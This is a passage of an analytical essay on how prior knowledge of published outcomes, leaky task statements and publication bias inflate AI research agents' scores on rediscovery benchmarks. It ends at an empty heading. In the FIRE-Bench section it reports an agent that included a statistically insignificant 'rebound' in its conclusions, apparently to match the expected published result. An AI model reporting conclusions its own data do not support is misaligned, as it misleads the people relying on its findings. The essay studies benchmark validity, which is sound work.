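Several results are easier to follow using odds, the probability that the method works divided by the probability that it doesn't. A positive result multiplies the odds by $0.8/0.1=8$, and a negative result multiplies them by $0.2/0.9$, or about 0.22. The agent that started at 1/32 reaches 67 percent after two positive results in a row, 94 percent after three, and 99 percent after four, when it is as confident as the other agent was after one.

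The starting probability matters just as much after a negative result. The agent that started at 0.9 still gives the method a probability of 67 percent and will probably look for a bug or run the test again. The agent that started at 1/32 now gives it 0.7 percent and will try something else, which means abandoning the right answer if the method does work.

Noise in the tests makes knowing the outcome more valuable. An agent that tests all 32 changes once can expect 3.1 false positives from the 31 that don't work. It then needs more compute to tell these apart from the change that does work, and there is a 20 percent chance that the first tests missed that change. An agent that knows which change to concentrate on avoids nearly all of this work.

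The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, is a well-documented case of updating on imperfect tests. An unsuccessful search of an area makes it less likely that the wreck is there but doesn't rule it out, because the searchers may have missed it. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone and colleagues (2014) calculated the probabilities in four steps, one each for the failed surface search, the failed attempt to hear the flight recorders' underwater beacons, and two failed sonar searches. The updated probabilities from each step became the prior for the next. The French accident investigation agency used the final probability map to plan the search that found the wreck in 2011.

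The beacon search had seemed to rule out the area where the wreck was later found. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) argues that a proper analysis would have left open two explanations, that the beacons were not working or that the search had missed working beacons. A researcher whose experiment fails faces the same problem, because either the idea or the code may be wrong.

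### Getting the method to work

In the basic model, an agent that tests the right change always succeeds. In practice, an agent may know the right change and still fail to implement it correctly.

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, measured how much an explicit description of the answer helps. Their tasks came from a public competition to train GPT-2, a small language model, to a fixed level of quality in the shortest time. Entrants had set a series of records that cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3. Each of the 19 tasks gave an agent the program behind one record and asked it to match the next. The score was the fraction of the human speed-up that the agent recovered, so an agent that cut the time from 10 minutes to 9 when the next record was 8 would score 50 percent.

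Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20 percent of the speed-up on average. With hints, OpenAI's o3-mini did best, recovering about 40 percent when it had pseudocode for the change and 46 percent when it also had a description in words and a short paper about it. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs. For one record that relied on a recent software component, adding the component's documentation slightly lowered both models' scores.

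These hints were much more detailed than outcome knowledge usually is, and the agents still got less than halfway with them. The agents used 2025 models, though, and a better programmer would lose less at this stage. Zhao and colleagues also note that their models may have seen some of the records in training. If so, the agents without hints had some outcome knowledge too, and the comparison understates its value.

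It might seem that knowing the answer is worth less to an agent that often makes mistakes, but the search model gives a different result. Suppose each attempt at the right change succeeds with probability $q$, and a failed attempt looks the same as a wrong idea. An agent without outcome knowledge has to go through the whole list repeatedly, and its expected cost is

$$N\,\frac{1-q}{q}+\frac{N+1}{2}.$$

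With 32 candidates and $q=1/2$, an agent that doesn't know the answer needs 48.5 hours on average, while an agent that knows it keeps trying the same candidate and needs two. Outcome knowledge reduces the expected time by a factor of 24, compared with 16.5 when implementation never fails. If $q$ is close to zero, neither agent will succeed within a realistic budget, and their test scores will differ little. The effect on scores could therefore grow as agents get better at implementing what they know.

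### How the other assumptions affect the estimate

In the basic model, all tests take the same amount of time. When they don't, it makes sense to start with the candidates that have the highest probability of being right per hour of testing. Researchers can often run a small trial first, which makes the search without outcome knowledge shorter than in the model. If a trial took a tenth as long as a full test and were completely reliable, an agent could find the right change in 1.65 hours on average and confirm it in one more, a total of 2.65 hours instead of 16.5.

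Unequal test times can also increase the time saved. Suppose the working change takes 10 hours to test because its benefit appears only in a large network, while the other 31 take one hour each. An agent that considers them equally likely to work will test the slowest one last and spend 41 hours. An agent that knows the answer spends 10, so it saves 31 hours, twice as much as in the basic model.

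Assuming that only one candidate works exaggerates the saving. If $m$ of the $N$ candidates work, the expected number of tests until the first success is $(N+1)/(m+1)$. If four of the 32 changes work, the search takes 6.6 hours on average. Batch normalization is probably such a case, since Santurkar and colleagues found that several other ways of normalizing gave similar benefits. An agent might find one of those without knowing what was in the 2015 paper.

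The model also assumes that each failure gives information about only one candidate. *Guesswork with Quantum Side Information* compares this with guessing a password, where an attacker can ask whether a particular guess is right but can't ask which half of the alphabetical list the password is in. An agent that could ask the second kind of question could find one candidate among 32 in five steps. A well-designed experiment can similarly give information about many candidates at once. For example, finding that training is slow because large steps make the error jump around unpredictably counts against every idea that addresses some other cause. The better an agent is at designing such experiments, the less it gains from already knowing the answer.

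The largest error is probably in the other direction. In the model, the agent starts with a list that includes the answer, but much of the difficulty in research is thinking of the right idea. Choosing from a list of 32 takes five bits. In the experiment by Wen, Ma and Liang described earlier, the generator needed an average of 56.8 bits just to reach the right research direction. No agent could test the number of possibilities this implies one by one, so without a hint it may never consider the right idea. The time saved by knowing the outcome therefore has no obvious upper limit.

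### When the prior is wrong

All the savings above depend on the agent's knowledge being correct. *Guessing with a Bit of Help* (2018) recounts a result by Arikan that side information reduces the expected number of guesses. This result holds for a searcher who knows how the information relates to the answer and how reliable it is. An agent that applies a lesson from one problem to another may not know this.

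*Reducing Guesswork via an Unreliable Oracle* (2017) studies a searcher who can ask one yes-or-no question and receives a wrong answer with probability $p$. Suppose the searcher asks which half of the 32 candidates contains the right one and tests that half first. If the answer is always right, the search takes 8.5 hours on average. If it is wrong one time in ten, the average is $0.9\times 8.5+0.1\times 24.5=10.1$ hours, still much less than the 16.5 hours expected without the answer. An answer that is wrong half the time doesn't help, and if it is wrong more often than that, a searcher who trusts it takes longer on average than one who ignores it.

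When tests give clear results, a confident mistake about one candidate adds little time to the search. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.9 to a change that doesn't work will test it first, see it fail and move on to the other 31. Its expected search time is 17 hours, half an hour more than with no prior.

The mistake wastes much more time when feedback comes only at the end. In the example with three choices, an agent that is sure of the wrong first option will test 64 useless combinations before it looks elsewhere, and its expected search time rises from 256.5 to 288.5 hours. If it can check each choice separately, the same mistake raises the expected time only from 13.5 to 14 hours. Sparse feedback increases both the benefit of correct knowledge and the harm from false beliefs, although the benefit here is seven times the harm. Following the hint saves time on average if it is right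 more than one time in eight, the rate for a random choice.

Noise also makes a wrong prior harder to correct. Suppose tests have the error rates given earlier, and the agent always tests the candidate it considers most probable. If it starts by assigning a probability of 0.9 to a change that doesn't work, it needs four negative results in a row before another candidate looks more probable. If it starts at 0.99, it needs six. One test in ten will be a false positive, and each takes one or two more negative results to cancel. An agent that assigns the change a probability of exactly 1 will never abandon it.

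The Air France search included a mistake of this kind. Searchers chose where to look using estimates of how debris had drifted, which were real evidence but led them to the wrong place. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, notes that the fourth unsuccessful search concentrated on a small rectangle relatively far from the crash site.

Test makers can create the same situation deliberately by changing a known problem so that the technique that originally succeeded no longer works. An agent that relies on knowing the original outcome should then do worse than one that doesn't, particularly if results are noisy or come late.

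Being sure that a solution exists can make a wrong prior more harmful, because the agent has no reason to give up and keeps searching in the same place. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026), an account of an attempt to solve a set of mathematical problems with AI, describes this kind of persistence failing on one problem, where eight hours of work on a single approach produced no proof. An intervention then forced a review of what kind of problem it was and what other approaches were available, and an elementary proof followed within fifteen minutes.

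## Rediscovery tasks and what their scores show

An agent that recovers a published finding seems to have shown research judgment, meaning that it can choose informative experiments and read their results correctly. That conclusion depends on four premises:

- Neither the task nor the model's training gave away the answer.
- The agent drew its conclusion from experiments it ran.
- Choosing and interpreting those experiments took judgment, and not just a standard procedure.
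- A conclusion that matches the paper is right, and one that differs from it is wrong.

An agent that knows the outcome already has much of the answer. It also needs less judgment to design an experiment, and it may report the expected result when its own data are unclear. Several recent benchmarks give some idea of how often these premises hold.

### How FIRE-Bench scores a conclusion

Wang and colleagues built the 30 main tasks of FIRE-Bench from papers about how language models behave. They had a language model arrange each paper as a tree, with the broadest research question at the top, narrower questions below it and individual experiments at the bottom. They then picked an experiment behind one of the paper's main figures or tables and gave the agent the question one level above it, along with the experiment's datasets and measure of success.

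A grading model counts the claims that match the paper's, which gives two numbers. Precision, $P$, is the share of the agent's claims that agree with the paper, and recall, $R$, is the share of the paper's claims that the agent recovered. The score combines them as

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

so an agent with a precision of 60 percent and a recall of 40 percent scores 48.

The researchers ran four agents three times on each task, mostly in August 2025. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest average, 46.7. Codex with GPT-5 scored 41.9, and the open-source agent OpenHands scored 37.9 with GPT-5 and 31.9 with the smaller o4-mini. Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores are out of date as a measure of what agents can do, but they are still useful for seeing what the test rewards.

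Scores varied widely between tasks. Codex averaged 91.7 on *Lost in the Middle*, the task about the position of relevant information in a long input. On a task about racial bias in medical predictions, two of the four agents scored zero in all three runs. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of experiment each task needs. For *Lost in the Middle*, an agent only has to change the position of the relevant document and measure accuracy. The bias task needs a controlled comparison, in which the researcher removes every sign of race from a patient's notes, records the model's predictions, and then adds back one racial label at a time.

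Most of the highest-scoring tasks had a fairly obvious procedure. *Lost in the Middle* received the lowest possible rating on the benchmark's difficulty scale. A high score on that task is weak evidence of judgment, even for an agent that had never seen the finding.

### Can an agent write its conclusion from memory?

Many of the papers came out before the models' training cutoffs. Wang and colleagues reply that an agent that has seen the paper must still write correct code, run it and draw conclusions from the output. This is a reasonable answer to worries about memorized code or text, because copying a passage from the paper doesn't produce a working experiment, but it is much weaker for outcome knowledge. An agent that knows accuracy follows a U-shape still writes and runs all of its own code, but it will make sure to test the beginning, middle and end of the input, and will look for a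 bug if the line comes out flat.

The scoring doesn't require the agent's data to support its conclusions either. The grading model only compares the agent's written claims with the paper's. The researchers traced only incorrect and missing claims back through the agents' logs, to find out what had gone wrong, so they would not have noticed a correct claim that the agent's data failed to support.

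One run on *Lost in the Middle* comes close to this. The agent tested GPT-3.5 on 200 questions with the relevant document in each of 20 positions. Accuracy was 53.4 percent for the first five positions, 42.7 percent for five in the middle and 45.1 percent for the last five. Accuracy clearly dropped from the beginning to the middle, but a difference as large as the one between the middle and the end would arise by chance about 28 percent of the time. The agent noted that this difference was not significant, but its main conclusions still included a mild rebound at the end, which the published U-shape requires.

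The agent may simply have described the pattern in its numbers. But in another example from the same task, an agent concluded that accuracy is best at the beginning and falls in later positions. The benchmark's error analysis lists its failure to mention a slight recovery at the end as an error. An agent that expects a U-shape is more likely to mention such a small recovery, which raises its score.

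A direct check would be to ask the same models the same questions without letting them run experiments, and to score their guesses the same way. The difference between the two scores would show how much the experiments contributed.

### Conclusions that contradict the paper

The agents often contradicted the papers, which would be rare if they were mainly writing down what they remembered. For the three agents with the stronger models, between 66 and 71 percent of incorrect claims were the opposite of the published finding or incompatible with it. About half of Claude Code's claims were incorrect, so roughly three in ten of all its claims conflicted with the paper.

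One such case comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, a 2024 paper published before the training cutoffs of all the models behind these agents. The task is to find out how a model's accuracy changes when it reviews and revises its own answers. One agent tested this on 30 school math problems, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 63 to 97 percent after two rounds of revision. The agent concluded that self-correction strongly improves math performance in stronger models.

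The 63 percent probably came from a fault in the experiment, such as answers in a format that the grading code couldn't read, since the older GPT-3.5 scored 83 percent on the same kind of problem before any revision. An agent that trusted the published result would have had a reason to look for the fault. This agent either didn't connect the question with the paper or gave more weight to its own data. A careful researcher would have questioned the low starting score even without knowing the paper, so the mistake shows poor judgment as well as little use of outcome knowledge.

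An agent can contradict the paper without making a mistake. In one run on the racial bias task, an agent reported that it had removed racial cues from the notes of 100 patients, added one of five racial labels to each, and asked GPT-3.5 to predict costs and length of stay. It found no significant differences in the predictions between labels. Only 182 of the 500 responses were usable, so this is weak evidence that no bias exists, but it is what the data showed. The paper had reported bias, so the agent would have scored higher by ignoring its data and stating the well-known result.

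Wang and colleagues checked whether their scoring had penalized valid conclusions. They classed only 4.5 to 10.9 percent of the claims scored as incorrect as plausible alternatives to the paper's finding. So for questions with a narrow factual answer, a mismatch with the paper is usually a real error.

### The comparison by training cutoff

If exposure to the papers raised scores, agents should do better on papers from before their model's cutoff than on later ones. Wang and colleagues made this comparison for the two OpenHands agents, separately for easy, medium and hard tasks.

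| Model | Difficulty | Average score before cutoff (tasks) | Average score after cutoff (tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) |
| o4-mini | Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) |
| o4-mini | Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) |
| GPT-5 | Easy | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| GPT-5 | Hard | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

Papers from before a model's cutoff have no consistent scoring advantage, but the groups are very small. On medium tasks, GPT-5 scored 21.4 points higher on papers from before its cutoff. A rough 95 percent interval, based on how much scores varied between tasks, runs from −5 to +47 points, so exposure may have had no effect or may have doubled the score.

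Adding ten tasks from other areas of machine learning reduced this difference to 6.9 points but widened o4-mini's gap on easy tasks from 16.8 to 22.5. The researchers claim only that they found no strong sign of contamination. The comparison also leaves out the two highest-scoring agents, Claude Code and Codex.

### Solving the problem a different way

Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025), in *AInstein*, tested what models can propose without running experiments. They took the abstracts of 1,214 papers accepted at a 2025 machine learning conference and had a language model rewrite each as a problem statement that left out the solution. A second model, without web access, then proposed a method and revised it in response to criticism. Language models also judged whether each proposal was feasible, would solve the problem, and matched the published approach.

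Of the proposals from GPT-OSS-120B, the best solver, 74 percent counted as successful but only 19 percent matched the paper. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the models were solving problems rather than recalling answers.

The gap is good evidence that the models weren't mostly retrieving the target papers, but it doesn't rule out that they knew from other papers which methods work. One problem was to make confidence estimates more reliable in neural networks that work on graphs. The published solution used spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses as neurons do. Both models that tried the problem instead proposed probabilistic methods that are established because researchers have reported success with them on similar problems. A model could propose these methods with no more insight than an engineer who adds batch normalization by default.

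The 74 percent is also hard to interpret because nobody implemented the proposals. With a different judge, the success rate rose to 84 percent. In a separate study with newer papers, 20 researchers compared the models' proposals with the human authors' solutions without knowing which was which. When they had a preference, they thought the model's proposal solved the problem better 73.5 percent of the time. The researchers agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The human solutions came from completed research and the models' proposals were untested, so these ratings probably reflect how convincing a proposal sounds at least as much as whether it would work. For example, a judge in 2015 could have approved dozens of sensible ideas for speeding up the Inception network, and only training runs would have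 shown which ones helped.

The low match rate doesn't show poor judgment either. Problems that ask for a method often have several good answers, unlike most questions in FIRE-Bench. A score based on matching the published method gives no credit to an agent that finds another good one.

### Running the code on recent papers

A test that runs the agent's code can give credit for any method that works. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took the code behind five 2025 conference papers and removed the method each paper had introduced. They left the datasets, the evaluation programs and the baselines (the earlier methods each paper had set out to beat). All five papers first appeared online after GPT-5's cutoff of September 30, 2024, the earliest by three weeks.

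An agent running GPT-5 tried each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. It beat the strongest baseline in one run out of 15. The task in that run was to explain which moments in a series of measurements led a model to its prediction. The agent scored 0.589 on one of the two main measures, against 0.463 for the published method and 0.448 for the baseline. It scored 0.525 on the other, below the baseline's 0.573. Averaging the ratios of the agent's scores to the baseline's puts the agent 11.5 percent ahead.

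This run is better evidence of research ability than a typical rediscovery because the target paper appeared eight months after the model's cutoff, the agent used a different method from the paper's, and the program measured an actual result. But the agent succeeded in only one of three attempts at the task, and on only one of the two measures.

The researchers then told the agent the central idea of each withheld method, without code or settings, in one extra run per task. No run with this hint beat the strongest baseline. On a task about learning new image categories without forgetting old ones, the agent implemented the idea faithfully and reached 78.5 percent accuracy, compared with 86.8 for the baseline and 88.0 for the published method. On a reinforcement learning task, the agent described the method correctly, but its program never generated the synthetic data the method depends on,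 and it scored about 2 percent of the published result. The hint may have helped on a task about splitting materials science text into tokens, where the agent reached 83 percent of the published score, compared with 49 percent in its best run without the hint.

Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution limited the agent more than ideas did. A failed rediscovery by an agent at this level is therefore poor evidence that the model lacked outcome knowledge.

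Later agents came closer on some tasks. In single runs with twice the time and budget, Codex with GPT-5.2 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 98 percent of the published score on the image task, but they averaged only 62 and 24 percent, respectively, across all five tasks. The researchers chose the papers with mid-2025 models in mind, so anyone testing a newer model has to check its cutoff again.

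### Guessing an idea from its references

Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction*, tested more recent models on ideas alone. They gave each model the titles and abstracts of the works a paper cites that were published before it, and asked for five hypotheses about what the paper proposed. Other models judged whether each hypothesis matched the paper's actual proposal. The 643 papers came from a 2026 machine learning conference and five *Nature* journals, and the tests ran in July 2026.

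Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the seven models, with 13.3 percent of its hypotheses matching on average across the six fields. Its lowest rate was 8.2 percent, in machine learning. A system in which the four best models reviewed one another's hypotheses and chose among them in a tournament reached 36.0 percent. Most of that gain came from more matches on the same papers, since the share of papers with at least one match was 57.1 percent, compared with 55.1 percent for the best single model in each field.

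Chen and colleagues also split the papers at March 22, 2026, the latest estimated cutoff among the seven models. All seven had higher match rates on the 407 earlier papers than on the 236 later ones, by 2.7 points on average, and the combined system's rate was 8.5 points higher. Some of this gap could be leakage, but the researchers warn that it doesn't measure memorization because the two sets differ in size and in their mix of fields.

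The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro supports that warning. Only 5 percent of all the papers were public by its January 2025 cutoff, so it could not have seen the great majority of the earlier set. Yet it too did better on that set, probably because the earlier papers were somewhat easier to guess.

The combined system still matched 31.1 percent on the later papers. No model could have read those papers in training, so the matches must come from the references and general knowledge of the fields.

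### Clues in the task statement

A reference list is a large clue because authors finish it after they know which idea worked, and they cite the work that the idea builds on. A paper that brings a technique from physics into machine learning will cite the physics. A researcher trying to speed up training in 2015 had to decide which parts of the literature mattered, but a model that receives the references of the batch normalization paper starts with that selection already made, including earlier work on normalizing a network's inputs.

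Datasets, measures and baselines can reveal an answer in a similar way. Test makers usually take all three from the target paper, whose authors chose them to suit the method or the finding. The measure in the Inception task implies that a large saving is possible. Baselines from one family suggest that the new method belongs to it too. If a question comes with one dataset of math problems, one of common-sense questions and one of questions that combine several facts, that selection suggests that the effect differs between them.

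In ResearchGym, the clue was sometimes explicit. The image task comes from a paper called *SD-LoRA*, which builds on LoRA, a way of adapting a large model by training small added matrices. One of the hints at the end of the task description recommends techniques based on or inspired by LoRA. The researchers examined more than 20 runs on this task, and all of them combined LoRA with a penalty for changing important weights. The researchers say that the description left the approach open, and they attribute the lack of variety to the baselines in the supplied code, which also contained LoRA. The hint is at least as likely an explanation.

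Mishra and colleagues tried to prevent such clues by having a judge rate each problem statement for leakage of the solution. Three models wrote statements for the same papers, so one can compare how often GPT-OSS-120B matched the published solution when given each set.

| Model that wrote the statements | Average leakage rating (lower is better) | Proposals matching the paper | Proposals judged successful |
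|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.2 | 18.1% | 72.1% |
| Mistral-24B | 1.9 | 16.4% | 77.9% |
| Qwen-235B | 1.7 | 14.6% | 77.3% |

Matches became rarer as leakage fell, but the success rate didn't drop. The other two solvers also matched least often on Qwen's statements, but they did best on Mistral's, so leakage can't be the only factor.

A problem statement can hint at a technique without naming it. The paper's main example of a successful rediscovery concerns an associative memory, a network that retrieves stored patterns, for hierarchical data. Two models independently proposed building it in hyperbolic space, as had the paper that introduced the method. The problem statement said that Euclidean representations distort deep, tree-like structures. This ruled out the default and described the kind of data for which hyperbolic space is the usual alternative.

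Some questions in FIRE-Bench suggest their own answers. One asks whether adding more model-generated detail to simulated people systematically makes a simulated population less accurate, and another asks what makes a model's errors snowball. The four agents averaged 75.5 and 71.4 on these two tasks, compared with 39.6 overall. But a leading question doesn't guarantee a high score. A question about racial bias also suggests a positive answer, and no agent averaged more than 34.2 on it.

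Every agent sees the same clues in a task statement, so the clues needn't distort a comparison between two agents, but they make it harder to say that either agent found the answer by itself. Outcome knowledge from training can differ from model to model, and it can combine with the clues. For example, a hint that recommends LoRA helps an agent more if the agent also knows which variants of LoRA have worked.

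### Scoring the evidence instead of the answer

*TruthInsightBench* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that rediscovery tasks reward agents for recovering a hidden study's result and have difficulty crediting a well-supported claim that the study never made. It instead gives agents a neutral goal and data from a published study, then scores the evidence for whatever they claim. A judge checks 29 items, such as whether the agent tested competing explanations and whether the result holds up under other reasonable analyses.

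Four agent programs, all running the same model, scored between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100 on 40 tasks. They earned about 35 of the 45 points for evidence a reader could check. They earned only about 2 of 15 for testing controls, 1 or 2 of 15 for robustness, and almost none of the 10 for confirming a result on other data. Much the same weaknesses kept agents from recovering the racial bias finding, but here an agent can't make up for them by stating the right conclusion.

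This scoring reduces the advantage of knowing the outcome but does not eliminate it. The studies date from 2018 to 2024, and *TruthInsightBench* does not claim that the model never saw them in training. A model that has learned which effect in the data turned out to be real can spend its whole budget testing that effect.

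## Which findings become test targets

A rediscovery task needs a published finding to score against. Most papers report successes, while many failed attempts leave no public record, so the existence of a task is evidence that some approach to the problem worked. An agent can use that evidence even if its training data contain nothing about the target paper.

### How failures drop out

Many negative results are never submitted for publication, because people whose ideas don't work usually move on to something else. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a study of publicly funded social science experiments in which researchers never wrote up about two thirds of their null results. Reviewers also prefer successes. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019), a critique of research practice, notes that it is hard to tell how much authors' reluctance and reviewers' choices each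 contribute to the shortage of negative results. Both contribute to *publication bias*, the tendency for successful results to be published more often than failures.

Test makers then select again, choosing findings that people care about, with public data and an experiment small enough for an agent to run. Du and Chung, for example, used papers that a conference had picked for talks. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 36 prediction tasks from papers in major scientific journals. They note that they could build each task only because its source study released its data, so the tasks don't represent the literature as a whole.

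The batch normalization paper easily passes all of these filters, each of which would exclude an idea for faster training that somebody tried for a week in 2014 and dropped.

### A hundred ideas and twelve papers

Suppose researchers try 100 ideas and 10 of them work. They publish all 10 successes and 2 of the 90 failures, and a test maker turns the 12 papers into questions about whether each idea works. A model that always answers "it works" gets 10 of the 12 right, or 83 percent. On the original 100 ideas, the same answer is right 10 percent of the time.

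With these numbers, the existence of a question about an idea also raises the odds that the idea works from 1:9 to 5:1. Every success gets published but only 2 in 90 failures do, so an idea that works is 45 times as likely to be published as one that doesn't.

By comparison, a model with some ability to predict which ideas work would approve, say, 80 percent of those that do and reject 80 percent of those that don't.

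| Set of ideas | Working | Failing | Accuracy of always answering "it works" | Accuracy of the model with judgment | Share of the ideas it approves that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they arise | 10 | 90 | 10% | 80% | 31% |
| Published | 10 | 2 | 83% | 80% | 95% |
| Balanced | 10 | 10 | 50% | 80% | 80% |

On the published ideas, the model with judgment scores lower than the one that always gives the same answer. It also looks far more useful than it is. If a laboratory followed its advice on new ideas, more than two thirds of the ideas it approved wouldn't work.

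Test makers can remove the advantage of always giving the same answer by showing two ideas and asking which did better. Exactly one answer is right, so knowing that most published ideas work doesn't help. If the order is random, always picking the first idea scores 50 percent.

Pairs from papers that propose a method and compare it with older ones introduce a new shortcut, which is to pick the newer method, because authors seldom publish a method that loses. If the newer method wins 95 percent of the time, a model that always picks it scores 95 percent. Even if only half of the pairs include the proposed method and the model picks at random on the rest, it scores $0.5\times 95+0.5\times 50=72.5$ percent. Removing dates from the descriptions may not prevent this, since a model has often learned roughly when a technique appeared.

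A test maker can rebalance the pairs so that the newer method loses as often as it wins, but this uses up data quickly. If the newer method wins 95 of 100 pairs, only 10 pairs fit into an evenly split set. Two alternatives waste less data. One is to report accuracy separately for pairs the newer method won and pairs it lost, as Wen and colleagues did with pairs drawn from single papers. The other is to draw pairs from leaderboards, as *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* does, so that both methods in a pair can be ones that papers proposed.

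### Logical leakage in tests of forecasting

Researchers who test how well a model predicts world events face a similar problem. They usually can't wait years for the answers, so they use backtesting, which means asking about events that have already happened but that the model's training data don't cover. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show that choosing the questions with knowledge of what came later can reveal the outcomes, even to a model that has seen no later text. They call this *logical leakage*.

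One of their examples is a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A researcher in 2025 can use it because the answer is known to be no. A model with no training data about her death can still answer correctly by using the fact that the test takes place in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody in 2025 could have confirmed a "yes".

Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published dataset had settled early in this way, and that at least 10 percent in another were trivial for the same reason. One question asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. The dataset contained only questions with an answer by January 2024, and the only answer possible that early was "yes".

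Questions written from news articles leak their answers in another way, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One example is whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. A forecaster would normally say no to such a specific question, but nobody would have thought to ask it unless a body had been found there.

To test how much a question's wording reveals about its answer, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model released in 2021 on earlier questions from a news-based dataset and tested it on later ones. It answered up to 80 percent of four-option questions correctly, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It couldn't have read about the events, so it must have learned something about how the questions and options were written.

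Some datasets add altered versions of each question that have the opposite answer. Paleka and colleagues consider this only a partial fix, because many of the questions are still too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. They also say they have no proof that correcting these flaws would overturn published claims about forecasting ability.

### Logical leakage in rediscovery tasks

A model trained only on text from before 2015 won't have read about batch normalization, but if it is given the Inception task, it can still infer several things about the published result. Whoever built the task needed a published result to compare with the agent's score. Papers mostly report successes, so the result is probably an improvement on the network supplied. The improvement is probably large, or the test maker would have chosen another paper. It also has to be achievable with the time and hardware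 provided.

The last inference can shorten the search by itself. If 12 of the 32 candidate changes need more hardware than the task provides, the agent can skip them, and its expected number of tests falls from 16.5 to 10.5. A researcher in 2015 with the same hardware would have had to skip them too, but couldn't have assumed that the working change was among the remaining 20.

Logical leakage can settle a yes-or-no question, but in a rediscovery task it reveals only that a method exists. Suppose again that a researcher thinks there is a 20 percent chance that one of the 32 changes works. Each change then has a 1 in 160 chance of working, so identifying the one that works takes 7.3 bits of information. Knowing that the task exists provides 2.3 bits, and the agent has to get the other 5 from experiments or from what it already knows.

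The inference is also less reliable when the withheld result is a finding rather than a method. For example, an agent that assumed a positive effect would get the FIRE-Bench task on self-correction wrong. The inference also depends on the agent suspecting that the task comes from past work. A request to match a withheld result makes that origin obvious, but a plain request to speed up a network may not.

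The experiment with the 2021 model would be easy to repeat here. A researcher could train an old, weak model on the task statements from one set of papers, then ask it to pick the withheld finding from four options for each paper in another set. A score well above 25 percent would show that the statements reveal part of the answer.

Selecting famous papers also makes ordinary leakage worse. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) models a leaked forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast $P$ and the true outcome $Y$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the outcome has weight $w$, the forecast is $(1-w)P+wY$. With squared error as the score, the honest forecast has an error of $b_0=(P-Y)^2$, and leakage lowers it by

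$$b_0\,w(2-w).$$

If an honest forecaster gave an event a probability of 0.1 and it happened, $b_0$ is 0.81, and a leak with $w=0.5$ subtracts 0.61 from that error. If the honest forecast was 0.9, the same leak subtracts less than 0.01. Leakage therefore matters most when the outcome was surprising and the model learned it well. Both conditions are likely to hold for a famous result. Few people in 2014 would have predicted that one paper would cut the training steps 14-fold, and thousands of later documents repeat that the method works.

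### Counting positive results in machine learning

Three studies give counts. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to code 56,800 papers for features such as shared code. It left out whether the results were positive, because the 400 randomly selected conference papers that earlier researchers had coded by hand included too few negative results to check the model against. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed programs that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research related to SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial examples of a rare class so that a classifier doesn't ignore it.

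| Source | What it counted | Positive | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coakley and colleagues | 400 papers from two AI conferences, 2013–2016 | 377 | 23 negative |
| McGreivy and Hakim | 232 abstracts that mention a positive or negative result | 220 | 12 mixed, none only negative |
| McGreivy and Hakim | 82 papers comparing speed or cost with a standard solver | 76 better | 4 worse, 2 similar or varied |
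| Intharah and colleagues | 69 papers proposing a method | 68 rank their own method best overall | 1 reports no advantage |

Intharah and colleagues chose papers they considered high-impact, so their set doesn't represent the literature, but it probably resembles what a test maker would pick. They add that the leading method in one study ranks below the newly proposed method in every later study that includes it. A model that always picked the newest method would do extremely well on pairs drawn from these papers.

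High shares like these don't prove publication bias. Researchers drop weak ideas early and keep adjusting the rest, so a high success rate among finished projects may be partly real. Measuring the bias directly requires a count of the ideas people tried, and these studies count only papers. Such direct evidence is thin for machine learning, and *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024) calls publication bias a less-studied cause of inflated results.

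McGreivy and Hakim came closer by comparing two groups of papers. All 76 papers in the first group claimed to beat standard solvers on speed or cost, and 80 percent said so in the abstract. The second group was a random sample of 60 papers on a type of neural network known to be slower than standard solvers. Only 12 percent of those papers reported the relative speed or cost anywhere in the text. McGreivy and Hakim call their findings evidence, not proof, that researchers underreport negative results, but they don't know what else would explain them.

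The clearest comparison comes from psychology, where some journals accept *registered reports*, which they agree to publish before anyone knows the result. Lee cites a study in which 96 percent of 152 standard papers reported positive results, compared with 44 percent of 71 registered reports. Part of the difference could arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses. The gap in machine learning may differ, but the study gives an idea of how large the effect can be.

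### Gains that shrink on re-testing

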